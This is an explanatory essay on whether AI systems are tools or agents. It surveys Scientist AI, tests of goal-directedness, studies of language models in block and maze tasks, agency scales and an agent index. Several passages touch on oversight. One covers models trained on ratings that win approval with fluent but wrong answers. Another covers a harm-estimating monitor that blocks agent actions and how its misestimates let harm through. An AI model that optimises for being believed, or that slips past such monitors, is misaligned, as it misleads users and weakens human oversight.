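Yudkowsky's argument is harder to assess because it was about a planner that reasons far beyond what its users can check, and booking a flight does not test that. There is some evidence for his worry about explanations. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and Branwen notes that the raters of GPT-3 and GPT-4 easily fell for answers that were fluent but wrong. Like the second route planner, a model trained this way scores higher when people accept what it writes, even if it can only write text.

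Karnofsky later became more concerned about the risks. He discussed this in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then ran. He had guessed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. After getting to know the field, he no longer believed that the experts had such reasons. His change of mind was about the experts and does not bear on whether the distinction is sound.

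### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues renewed the case for AI systems that do not act. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to explain the world, not to act in it or please its users. One part produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to track uncertainty, so that if two theories fit the data equally well, the system does not answer confidently as though one of them were true. Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in the same year to develop Scientist AI.

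The plan resembles Drexler's honest adviser, because the system should aim for a correct probability and get no reward for being believed. The plan depends on training that produces such a system. A model trained on human writing also learns how people persuade each other, so its developers would need a way to check that it does not use those techniques to influence the reader.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to guard agents. An agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and other software blocks the action if the probability is too high. This partly answers Branwen, since customers could keep their agents. Safety would then depend on the estimate's accuracy. With a limit of 1 per cent, an action with a real 5 per cent chance of causing harm would go ahead if Scientist AI put the chance at 0.5 per cent. Someone also has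 to define harm, which raises the same problem as Yudkowsky's example of the grandmother and her music collection.

Anyone who controls Scientist AI could put it in a loop, asking which action would most probably achieve some aim, carrying out the answer and asking again. The whole system would then be an agent, even though the model would be unchanged. Tool AI already had this difficulty in 2012.

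### Four conditions for an act

If the same calculation can end in advice or in action, one might want a rule for telling them apart. Rashid (2026), in *From Recommender to Actor*, proposes four conditions under which an output stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, Rashid's account of how he came to write the paper, puts them as questions:

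- Causal efficacy: can the system change something outside itself?
- Autonomy: does it choose the means, or does it only follow a precise instruction?
- Irreversibility: would the consequences be hard to undo?
- Moral salience: does the action matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, Rashid says, the system has "delegated executable authority". He wants to preserve the time between knowing something and acting on it, when a person can still ask whether to act.

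The list of conditions is too strict to define an act. A program acts when it sends a colleague a harmless reminder, though little depends on it, and when it deletes a hospital's records on a precise instruction, though it chose nothing. The conditions work better for identifying the acts that most need safeguards, but deleting the records should still count among those acts even though the program lacked autonomy.

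Recommending an action is harder to distinguish from carrying it out when people always follow the recommendation. Imagine a hospital program that calculates insulin doses. On one ward it controls a pump, and on another it displays the dose for a nurse to inject. The nurse has followed every recommendation for a year.

Autonomy and moral salience are the same on both wards, since the calculation and the patients' interests are the same. Irreversibility differs a little, because the nurse can disregard a number on a screen until she gives the injection. Most of the disagreement will be about causal efficacy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a level of causal impact at which a person must interpret or carry out every output before it affects the physical world. The displayed dose would be at that level. Yet if the program had shown a different number,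 the patient would have received a different dose, as with the pump.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) explains how both answers can seem right. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which variables an observer puts into the causal model. If the model includes the nurse's decision, she is a natural candidate for the source of the injection. If it includes only the program's output and the patient's dose, the program looks like the source.

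The choice of variables should still depend on how the nurse makes her decisions. If she followed every recommendation for a year, she may have checked each one and agreed with it, or she may have been willing to inject whatever the screen showed. The hospital could find out which by inserting a dangerously high dose into a training exercise. If she stops, her decision belongs in the model, and the program was advising her. If she prepares the injection, the screen controls the dose almost as completely as the pump does.

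The difference also matters for a common safeguard. *Never the Number* (2026) sets the rule that a component that can make things up may influence which action a system proposes but never which action it executes, and requires a person to confirm the request first. With the nurse who checks, this kind of rule can stop a bad dose. With the nurse who injects whatever she sees, anything that influences the proposal also influences the injection, and pressing "confirm" would not mean she had made a decision. Officials who sign whatever a program recommends raise the same problem, complicated by the fact that the law treats the decision as theirs.

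## Tests for whether a system pursues a goal

Pursuing a goal is different from carrying out actions, so it needs its own tests. An insulin pump acts every time it delivers a dose, but few people would say it is trying to keep the patient well. People readily say that a chess program is trying to win, even if it only displays its moves. Several proposed tests start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

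### Dennett's three stances

Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance uses what the thing's makers built it to do, and assumes it works. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

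Someone could take any of these stances towards configuration C, which files the resident's permit application. From the physical stance, they would have to calculate the voltages in the computer's chips. From the design stance, they could read in the documentation that the program asks a question whenever a required field is empty. From the intentional stance, they would say that configuration C wants to file a valid application and doesn't know how high the garage will be, so it will ask.

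In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett claimed that if the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in many situations, that is enough for the thing to have beliefs and desires. A falling stone does not qualify. Orseau, McGill and Legg explain in *Agents and Devices* (2018) that anyone who says a stone wants to reach the ground still has to account for its curved path, which Newton's laws predict directly.

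The standard objection to the intentional stance is that it makes agency depend on the observer. People use the stance because they can't predict behavior from physics alone. A being that could calculate the path of every particle wouldn't need it, and might conclude that nothing on Earth has beliefs. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take the stance to mean roughly that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

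Dennett replied that observers can choose which stance to take, but not whether it works. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order. Countless other movements would have placed the same order, and Martians who did not see this would miss something real about the stock market. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. If so, working out a program's mechanism would not show that it has no goals.

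The reply is convincing for the stockbroker, since no rule about finger movements would predict his orders nearly as well as attributing a goal to him. It is less helpful for a simple machine, where a mechanical rule may be just as short and accurate as a description of a goal.

### Comparing a device with an agent

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" responds to its inputs according to a rule. An "agent" picks the actions that best serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer supplies a record of what the system perceived and did, the rules and goals to consider, and a model of how actions affect the surroundings. The calculation then has three steps:

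1. Give "device" and "agent" a prior probability of 1/2 each.
2. Work out the likelihood of the recorded behaviour under each hypothesis, averaging over the possible rules or goals.
3. Divide the agent's likelihood by the sum of the two likelihoods. The result is the probability that the system is an agent.

The third step is Bayes' rule, in which the equal priors cancel out.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they calculated that it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the shortest route took 36. After 100 random steps, the probability that it was an agent was 0.08.

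Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain an intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge" between device and agent. They give no figures for it, but their formulas are easy to apply to an invented example. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees takes ten readings, five below 20 and five above, and turns the heater on at every cold reading and off at every warm one.

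An observer who thinks the system is a device doesn't know how it responds to cold, and learns by counting its earlier responses. They give "on" a probability of 1/2 at the first cold reading, 2/3 at the second, and so on up to 5/6 at the fifth. These probabilities multiply to 1/6. The probabilities for the warm readings also multiply to 1/6, so the likelihood of all the responses, if the system is a device, is 1/36, or 0.0278.

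An observer who thinks the thermostat is an agent might consider three equally probable goals, which are to keep the room near 20 degrees, to make it as hot as possible and to make it as cold as possible. Under the first goal, the thermostat took the best action all ten times. The observer has to learn only how reliable the thermostat is, so the probability assigned to each action rises from 1/2 for the first to 10/11 for the tenth, and the product of all ten is 1/11. Each of the other goals fits the action at only five of the ten readings, and the product is 1/2,772. The average of the three products is about 0.0305.

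The probability that the thermostat is an agent is therefore 0.0305 / (0.0305 + 0.0278), or 0.52. Other lists of goals give other answers.

| Goals considered | Likelihood as an agent | Likelihood as a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 20 degrees only | 0.0909 | 0.0278 | 0.77 |
| The three goals above | 0.0305 | 0.0278 | 0.52 |
| Near 20 degrees, and nine goals that each fit half the readings | 0.0094 | 0.0278 | 0.25 |

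The thermostat did the same thing in all three cases. More readings would not remove the problem. With 100 readings and three goals, the probability rises to 0.90, but largely because this observer has to learn the responses to cold and warmth separately. Someone who already knew the rule "heat when it is cold" could predict the thermostat just as well without mentioning a goal.

The grid experiments have the same weakness. When the triangle followed the walls, the calculation classed it as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but all four goals on their list were balloons, so the calculation could not have identified avoiding walls as a goal. They call the result a subjective probability, which seems right.

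### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such a comparison covers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

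In one example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it heads for only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with a probability of 0.30. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn of the change, will start heading left. If it keeps heading right, the cheese was probably not its reason for doing so.

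The test requires results from experiments in which a researcher changes how one part of a system works and records which other parts respond. One algorithm draws a graph of these responses. A second uses the graph to work out which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. The output is a diagram showing who makes each decision and for what purpose.

Kenton and colleagues also apply their definition to the thermostat. Suppose that someone reverses the heater, so that turning it on cools the room. At 18 degrees the thermostat turns it on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. It does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent. The same is true of most programs trained by reinforcement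 learning. The finished program follows a fixed policy and fails the test, while the training process passes. (Whose goal it is, the thermostat's or the designers', is a further question.)

Language models are harder to classify. Their parameters are also fixed after training, but someone can use the input to tell a model about a change. Suppose the permit office informed configuration C that the function for filing applications now withdraws them. If the model stopped calling the function and looked for another way to file, it would have adapted without retraining. If it kept calling the function, it would resemble the thermostat. The office could run this experiment in an afternoon, but success would show only that the model could adapt to that one change.

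This test handles the rock better than the first one does, but the researcher has to control the system's surroundings and decide beforehand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them. The answer is yes or no, so a system that adapts a little counts the same as one that adapts fully.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a system a numerical score based on how much better one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The researcher must choose which of the system's outputs count as decisions, supply a goal or a family of possible goals to test, and be able to run different policies in the system's environment.

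MacDermott and colleagues first work out what behaviour the goal predicts. Because a system may pursue a goal badly, they consider every level of success it could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal. They then find which of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour, measuring accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the system did. Finally, they subtract the accuracy of random guessing.

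In one version of the mouse example, the mouse knows where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

Score = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so would a mouse that always ran away from it. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues defend the high score for running away by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and add that anyone who objects can make the score negative in such cases.

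The measure was tested in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where a program had to reach a goal square without going over a cliff and wind sometimes blew it off course. The score fell towards zero as the program chose more of its actions at random. It also fell as the goal grew from one square to as many as four, even though the program still behaved optimally, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the program was trying to reach it.

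The score depends heavily on which variables the researcher measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. A system may also get a low score because the researcher did not measure the variables its goal concerns. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness.

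### Is agency arbitrary or only relative?

All three tests require the observer to choose something first. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that this is unavoidable. The paper takes a common four-part definition of agency and finds that each part depends on a prior choice. It calls a set of such choices a reference frame.

| Property | Choice needed first | In the case of the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
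| A boundary that separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary runs | It could include the heater, or the designers |
| Being the source of its own actions | Which causes to consider | The cause could be the thermostat, or the person who set it to 20 |
| A goal | What counts as a meaningful goal | One that is stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting 20 degrees |
| Adapting its actions to the goal | Which changes count as adapting | Turning on in the cold is a change, but it follows a fixed rule |

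The third choice is the most difficult. A classic result about inferring goals from behaviour is that a goal that values every outcome equally fits anything a system does. To rule out empty goals like this one, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for goals that are simple or that help with prediction.

If agency is relative to a frame, it need not be arbitrary. A passenger walking through a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and much faster relative to the track, and both speeds can be measured. Similarly, the thermostat can, without contradiction, fail the test in *Discovering Agents* when the system includes only the thermostat and pass when it also includes the designers.

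The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* offers no such rule, no formal definition of a frame and no formal proof, and it leaves open how to choose a frame. It calls the choices "arbitrary", but in practice the right choice often depends on the question being asked. An engineer who wants to know whether the heating will cope with a wiring mistake has to draw the boundary around the installed thermostat, because the designers will not be there to fix it. A historian who asks why thermostats have improved has to include the designers. The result becomes arbitrary if someone picks the frame afterwards to get the answer they want.

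*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the framework a researcher used to describe it. Some of their examples against the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues are weak. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The measure should give zero in both cases, which seems right, because the supposed goal does not help predict what the mouse does.

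Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about how precisely to describe a goal is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can rule out some of these by swapping the cheese for something else, but there is always a more detailed description they have not tested. They also point out that the measure assumes a single agent. If two mice are racing for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the other mouse has to reason about its rival's reasoning, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

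The tests can still be useful. Rajcic and Søgaard ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. An engineer may not care whether a program's goal is cheese in general or only mozzarella, as long as the description predicts what the program will do next.

### Results for language models

Studies of language models have mostly used tasks in which the researchers set the goal. It can be difficult to separate a system's pursuit of a goal from its ability to reach it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, criticize the usual tests of AI agents for mixing up the two by counting completed tasks.

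Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, and random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres. A model could reach 17 centimetres if it used its full measuring ability, but it reaches 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that was worse at measuring might be capable of only 16 centimetres. If it reached 16, it would score 1 despite building a lower tower.

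Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a simulated world of three to five blocks. There were four tasks:

- Build the tallest two-block tower, using a measuring function that gives slightly wrong heights. The model can measure as often as it likes.
- Work out how to divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
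- Work this out and then build the towers, while 20 per cent of actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear as distractions.
- Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

They estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on the parts of a task, such as measuring one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in the separate tests. They ran each task and each part 30 times for each number of blocks.

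Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built two uneven towers without doing so.

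The score did not depend only on ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to order, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, though all the tasks involved blocks. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not bring it up to its full ability.

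A low score can have more than one explanation. If developers trained a model to be brief, it could be pursuing brevity at the expense of the tower. Everitt and colleagues say they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they compare the models to animals, which save energy while looking for food. The method also assumes that a model knows how to combine the parts of a task. The researchers' records suggest the models nearly always did, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

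*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved one step at a time through mazes it could see in full. The share of its moves that were optimal fell as the mazes got larger and had more walls. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

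Later tests added objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards it. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent when there was no key.

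By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the goal of collecting keys might predict some of these moves. The model may also have learned from text about games that keys are worth having, and gone for the key out of habit rather than for any use it had. To find out, researchers could adapt the test in *Discovering Agents* by making the run end in failure if the model picks up the key, and telling the model so. If it still went for the key, habit would be the better explanation.

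Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Recovering the map is useful because a model can pursue the goal sensibly and still take a wrong turn if its map is wrong.

Rajcic and Søgaard had doubted that probes could find goals. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks on one of two invented tasks, and a probe that read the networks' parameters could not identify which task a network had learned. This result is compatible with that of Arghal and colleagues, who read the activity of a single model while it worked, because Rajcic and Søgaard compared many separate networks, which can solve the same task with quite different parameters. A program could store a goal's position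 and never use it, so a map that includes the position is not the same as a goal. Stronger evidence would come from moving the goal on the model's internal map and checking whether the model headed for the new position.

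## Replacing the two-way division with degrees

Several groups of researchers now list dimensions of agency and assess how far a system goes on each, rather than asking whether it is an agent. A score for goal pursuit alone leaves out much of what people mean by agency, because a system can pursue a goal persistently and still need someone's approval for every step.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to type the queries, read the papers, follow up their bibliographies and write the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic. Nobody tells it how to do the task (underspecification), and nobody steps in between its actions and their effects (directness of impact). These are two of the four dimensions of agency that Chan and colleagues describe, and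 the others are goal-directedness and long-term planning. They distinguish agency from autonomy because a factory robot can work for long periods without an operator and still make only the product it was set up to make.

Chai and Railton picture each agent as a point in a space with one axis for each capacity. A motion-sensitive light switch would be close to zero on every axis. A sponge larva would be a little further out, since it can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle, but cannot plan.

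### Ability, permission and disposition

The table includes lists from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel). The lists overlap, but their dimensions measure different kinds of things. Some concern ability, or what a system can do. Others concern permission, or what people have connected the system to and let it do without asking. Others concern disposition, or what the system tends to do when it has more than one option.

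| List | Ability | Permission | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, long-term planning | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability | Independent execution | |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity, generality | Autonomy, efficacy | |
| Boddy and Joseph | | | Preference rigidity, independent operation, goal persistence |
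| Chai and Railton | Representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy | | |

Some of these could go in two columns. Efficacy, a system's power to affect its surroundings, depends on both its abilities and where people put it.

Every list includes something like independence, but the lists put it in different columns. Suppose configuration C fills in the resident's form, then stops and asks her to check it. The model may be unable to tell whether the form is right, or the city may have blocked filing until she confirms. It may also be that the model could file the form correctly and has permission to, but its training has made it inclined to ask. The resident sees the same question in all three cases, but a better model would help only in the first, a change of settings only in the second, and further training only in the third.

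Boddy and Joseph want to control dispositions directly. They propose "agency sliders", which would use probes to find the internal activity associated with a disposition such as goal persistence. Software would then strengthen or weaken that activity until a second probe gave the desired reading, on a scale from −1 to 1. A regulator could set a ceiling for each industry. Boddy and Joseph have not tested the idea and accept that it needs testing. They also regard agency as independent of intelligence. This is doubtful for goal persistence as they define it, because a system that persists by changing its strategy after a failure must be able to find another strategy.

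### Scores for the permit office

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give levels for each of their dimensions, so a reader can score the four configurations. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that acts only as its principal dictates, to 5, for one that performs all its tasks without oversight. Goal complexity is 0 for a system with no goal, 1 for one that pursues a single goal fairly directly, and 3 for one that breaks its goal into subgoals.

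Efficacy combines two rankings. The system's impact can be minor (1), intermediate (2) or comprehensive (3). Its environment can be simulated (1), one it affects only through people (2) or physical (3). The efficacy level is the sum of the two numbers minus 1, except that a system that can only observe gets 0.

| Configuration | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shows the rules | 1 | 2 | 1 |
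| B: writes an answer | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C: files the application | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D: grants or refuses permits | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The four configurations hardly differ in generality, the remaining dimension, because they all deal only with permits. Configuration C gets 3 for autonomy because it does most of the work alone but depends on the resident for an essential fact, the height of her garage. Configuration D gets 1 for goal complexity, assuming it reads each application once and produces a verdict.

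Configuration C is at least as high as B on every dimension, so it is reasonable to call C more agentic. C and D can't be ranked this way. The totals of their levels, 8 for C and 9 for D, are meaningless because the levels are only ranks, and nobody has shown that one step of autonomy equals one step of goal complexity.

The efficacy scores are also odd. A refused permit can change what someone does with her land for years, but it affects the physical world only through people who comply with it, so D gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. A robot vacuum cleaner also gets 3, for minor effects on a physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these levels as initial guidance and say the weights may need to change for particular uses. But different weights would not be enough for a permit office, because neither ranking accounts for legal authority.

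The city can change D's scores while keeping the same model. If approvals take effect at once but refusals go to an official, autonomy falls from 5 to 4. If an official decides every case after reading the model's verdict, autonomy falls to 3, and efficacy arguably falls to 2. In both cases, the model reads the same applications and produces the same text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say more generally that one model's profile may vary hugely with its tools and environment. The lower scores assume that the official judges the cases herself. If she always follows the model's recommendation, residents are no better off than with autonomy at 5.

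### Products on the market

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, had to turn degrees back into a yes-or-no rule in order to decide which products to include. Their index succeeds a broader one by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*. To qualify as agentic, a product had to meet four conditions:

- It performs most of a task independently, though it may need the user for critical decisions.
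- It can reliably make at least three tool calls of its own in response to a general request.
- It can choose its tools and change things on a computer.
- It can handle incomplete instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The product also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and suitable for general purposes. It needed either substantial public interest or an important developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion. Of 95 candidates, 30 met the criteria on 31 December 2025. None of the permit office's configurations would meet them, since each does only one kind of work. Configuration D would also fail the condition about tools, despite its power over residents.

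The index grades autonomy on a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel number their levels differently, and according to Staufer and colleagues, their level 3 corresponds to level 2 on this scale.

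| Type of product | Number | Usual level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while a customer designs them, 3 to 5 in operation |

Many products operate at more than one level. ChatGPT's single interface ranges from answering questions, at level 1, to acting on websites, at level 4, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise when a request will have real consequences. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build agents that need approval for their actions by default, but if a customer sets an agent to start automatically when a database changes, it can run without approval and reach level 5.

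The researchers based these levels on public documents and demonstrations, because they did not run experiments on the products. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (eight for each product). Only four products had safety evaluations of the agent itself and not just of the underlying model. Four others could act on their own but had no documented way for a user to stop them.

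### Official definitions

The best-known official scale of autonomy is for cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers defines six levels, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but someone must be ready to take over. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their own autonomy scale from it.

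General definitions of AI are much looser. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and that operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The OECD's definition, revised in 2023, also says that AI systems differ in autonomy. Neither definition separates agents from other AI systems. Configurations B and D would both count as AI systems under the Act, which sets duties largely according to the risks of a system's use.

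### Redefining the word or dropping it

Bent argues that the word "agent" now covers too much to be useful in research. One paper at an AI conference used it for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while another at the same conference used it for programs that learned games such as hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning. A test designed for one kind of agent may be useless for the other.

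Bent would keep the word "agent" for systems that meet the three minimum conditions, and grade them as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, goal-directed behaviour, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. A standard robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold for goals and at the intermediate level for coherence, because it stores a map and a record of its cleaning. But Bent also says that it has a single cleaning objective and cannot improve with experience. On a strict reading, it might therefore fail the condition that goals must adapt, and it does not seem to reach even the threshold for learning. Bent's most practical recommendation is that researchers state which dimensions they are studying and to what degree. This avoids the problem, because they could do it without agreeing on what an agent is.

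In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) think that the word "agent" may be holding research back. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things. They call current AI agents "agentic" because these systems only give an impression of agency. They argue that words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing precise to a description of a language model, whose operations are all calculations on large arrays of numbers. They would rather see more work on world models, distributed systems and materials that compute.

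They are right that the calculations can be described without those words. But someone predicting whether configuration C will ask for the garage's height learns more from its task and the information it lacks than from billions of multiplications. This is close to Dennett's reply about the stockbroker. Gardner and Baulin also analysed the research literature and found a persistent gap between theory and practice, but this is evidence about what researchers write and does not show that a different framework would produce better systems.

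In *An Agent or a Tool?* (*Contemporary Aesthetics*, 2025), Holtgrave favors calling AI a tool, though he observes that it does not quite fit the ordinary idea of either a tool or an agent. He accepts that AI can be described as an agent, but asks what the description adds when a human agent is already involved.

Holtgrave's example is a painter who buys a painting robot. At first the robot often produces something unexpected, but with practice the painter learns which commands give which results and uses it as she uses a brush. A visitor without this knowledge thinks the robot made the picture. He concludes that people see agency in such a machine because they do not know how to use it. The painter does not need to understand the mechanism, just as a photographer does not need to know the physics of a camera. Some randomness doesn't matter either, since a person can deliberately leave part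 of a result to chance.

He borrows Martin Heidegger's idea that a thing is a tool because of its place among other tools and tasks. A hammer is for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, and boards are for building walls. AI becomes a tool in the same way when a doctor uses it to make a diagnosis and then uses the diagnosis to choose a treatment.

The argument suits art, where one person gives the commands and judges the results. It is weaker as a general argument, because a person can also know how to get the desired result from an agent. An experienced manager, for example, may know exactly how to brief each member of her staff. Holtgrave considers a similar case, a labourer on a building site who is both an agent and a tool, and replies that the manager's lack of skill would not explain the labourer's failures. But this reply assumes that the labourer is an agent in a stronger sense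 than the robot, which the painter's skill does not show.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Things that differ by degree can also differ in kind, just as water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature. Chai and Railton suggest that clusters in their space might correspond to different types of agent. If most systems were either very low or very high on all the capacities, with few in between, that would give the old two-way division some support. The AI Agent Index cannot show whether there is such a gap, because its inclusion rule excludes systems at the low end.

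Most of the scales still include a yes-or-no question about whether a system is an agent at all. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) proposes eight dimensions with levels that begin at "non-agentic". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something without a goal is not an agent. Configuration A scored 1 for goal complexity only on the assumption that finding the right passages counts as its goal. Someone who thinks that the goal belongs entirely to the resident would give it 0, which would make it a non-agent rather than a weak agent. The scale cannot settle whether configuration A has a goal, because a person has to decide that before giving a score.

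High scores also leave open whether a system has a purpose of its own. A program could reach the top level for autonomy and goal complexity while doing only what its user asked. Among the dimensions in these lists, preference rigidity comes closest to this idea of purpose, since it measures whether a system keeps the same priorities whatever task it receives. But the system's developers may have trained those priorities into it.

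## Whether an AI system has goals and mental states of its own

Developers can train a system to keep the same priorities across tasks, but many people would say those priorities still belong to the developers. Others say that a program cannot act because it has no beliefs or desires and so cannot intend anything. The two objections are independent. A system might have real desires that all come from its developers, and few people think a sunflower has beliefs even though it has no developers.

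### The derived-goal objection

A derived goal is a goal that a system has only because someone else gave it one. In 2026 Information Age republished an article from The Conversation which denies, on these grounds, that AI agents are really agents. Its argument has three premises:

1. A system is an agent only if its goals do not depend on someone else's.
2. People set the goals that ultimately drive an AI system, by programming and instructing it.
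3. The sub-goals that an AI system generates have no meaning apart from the goals that people set.

It follows that today's AI systems are not agents, however complex and unexpected their sub-goals may be.

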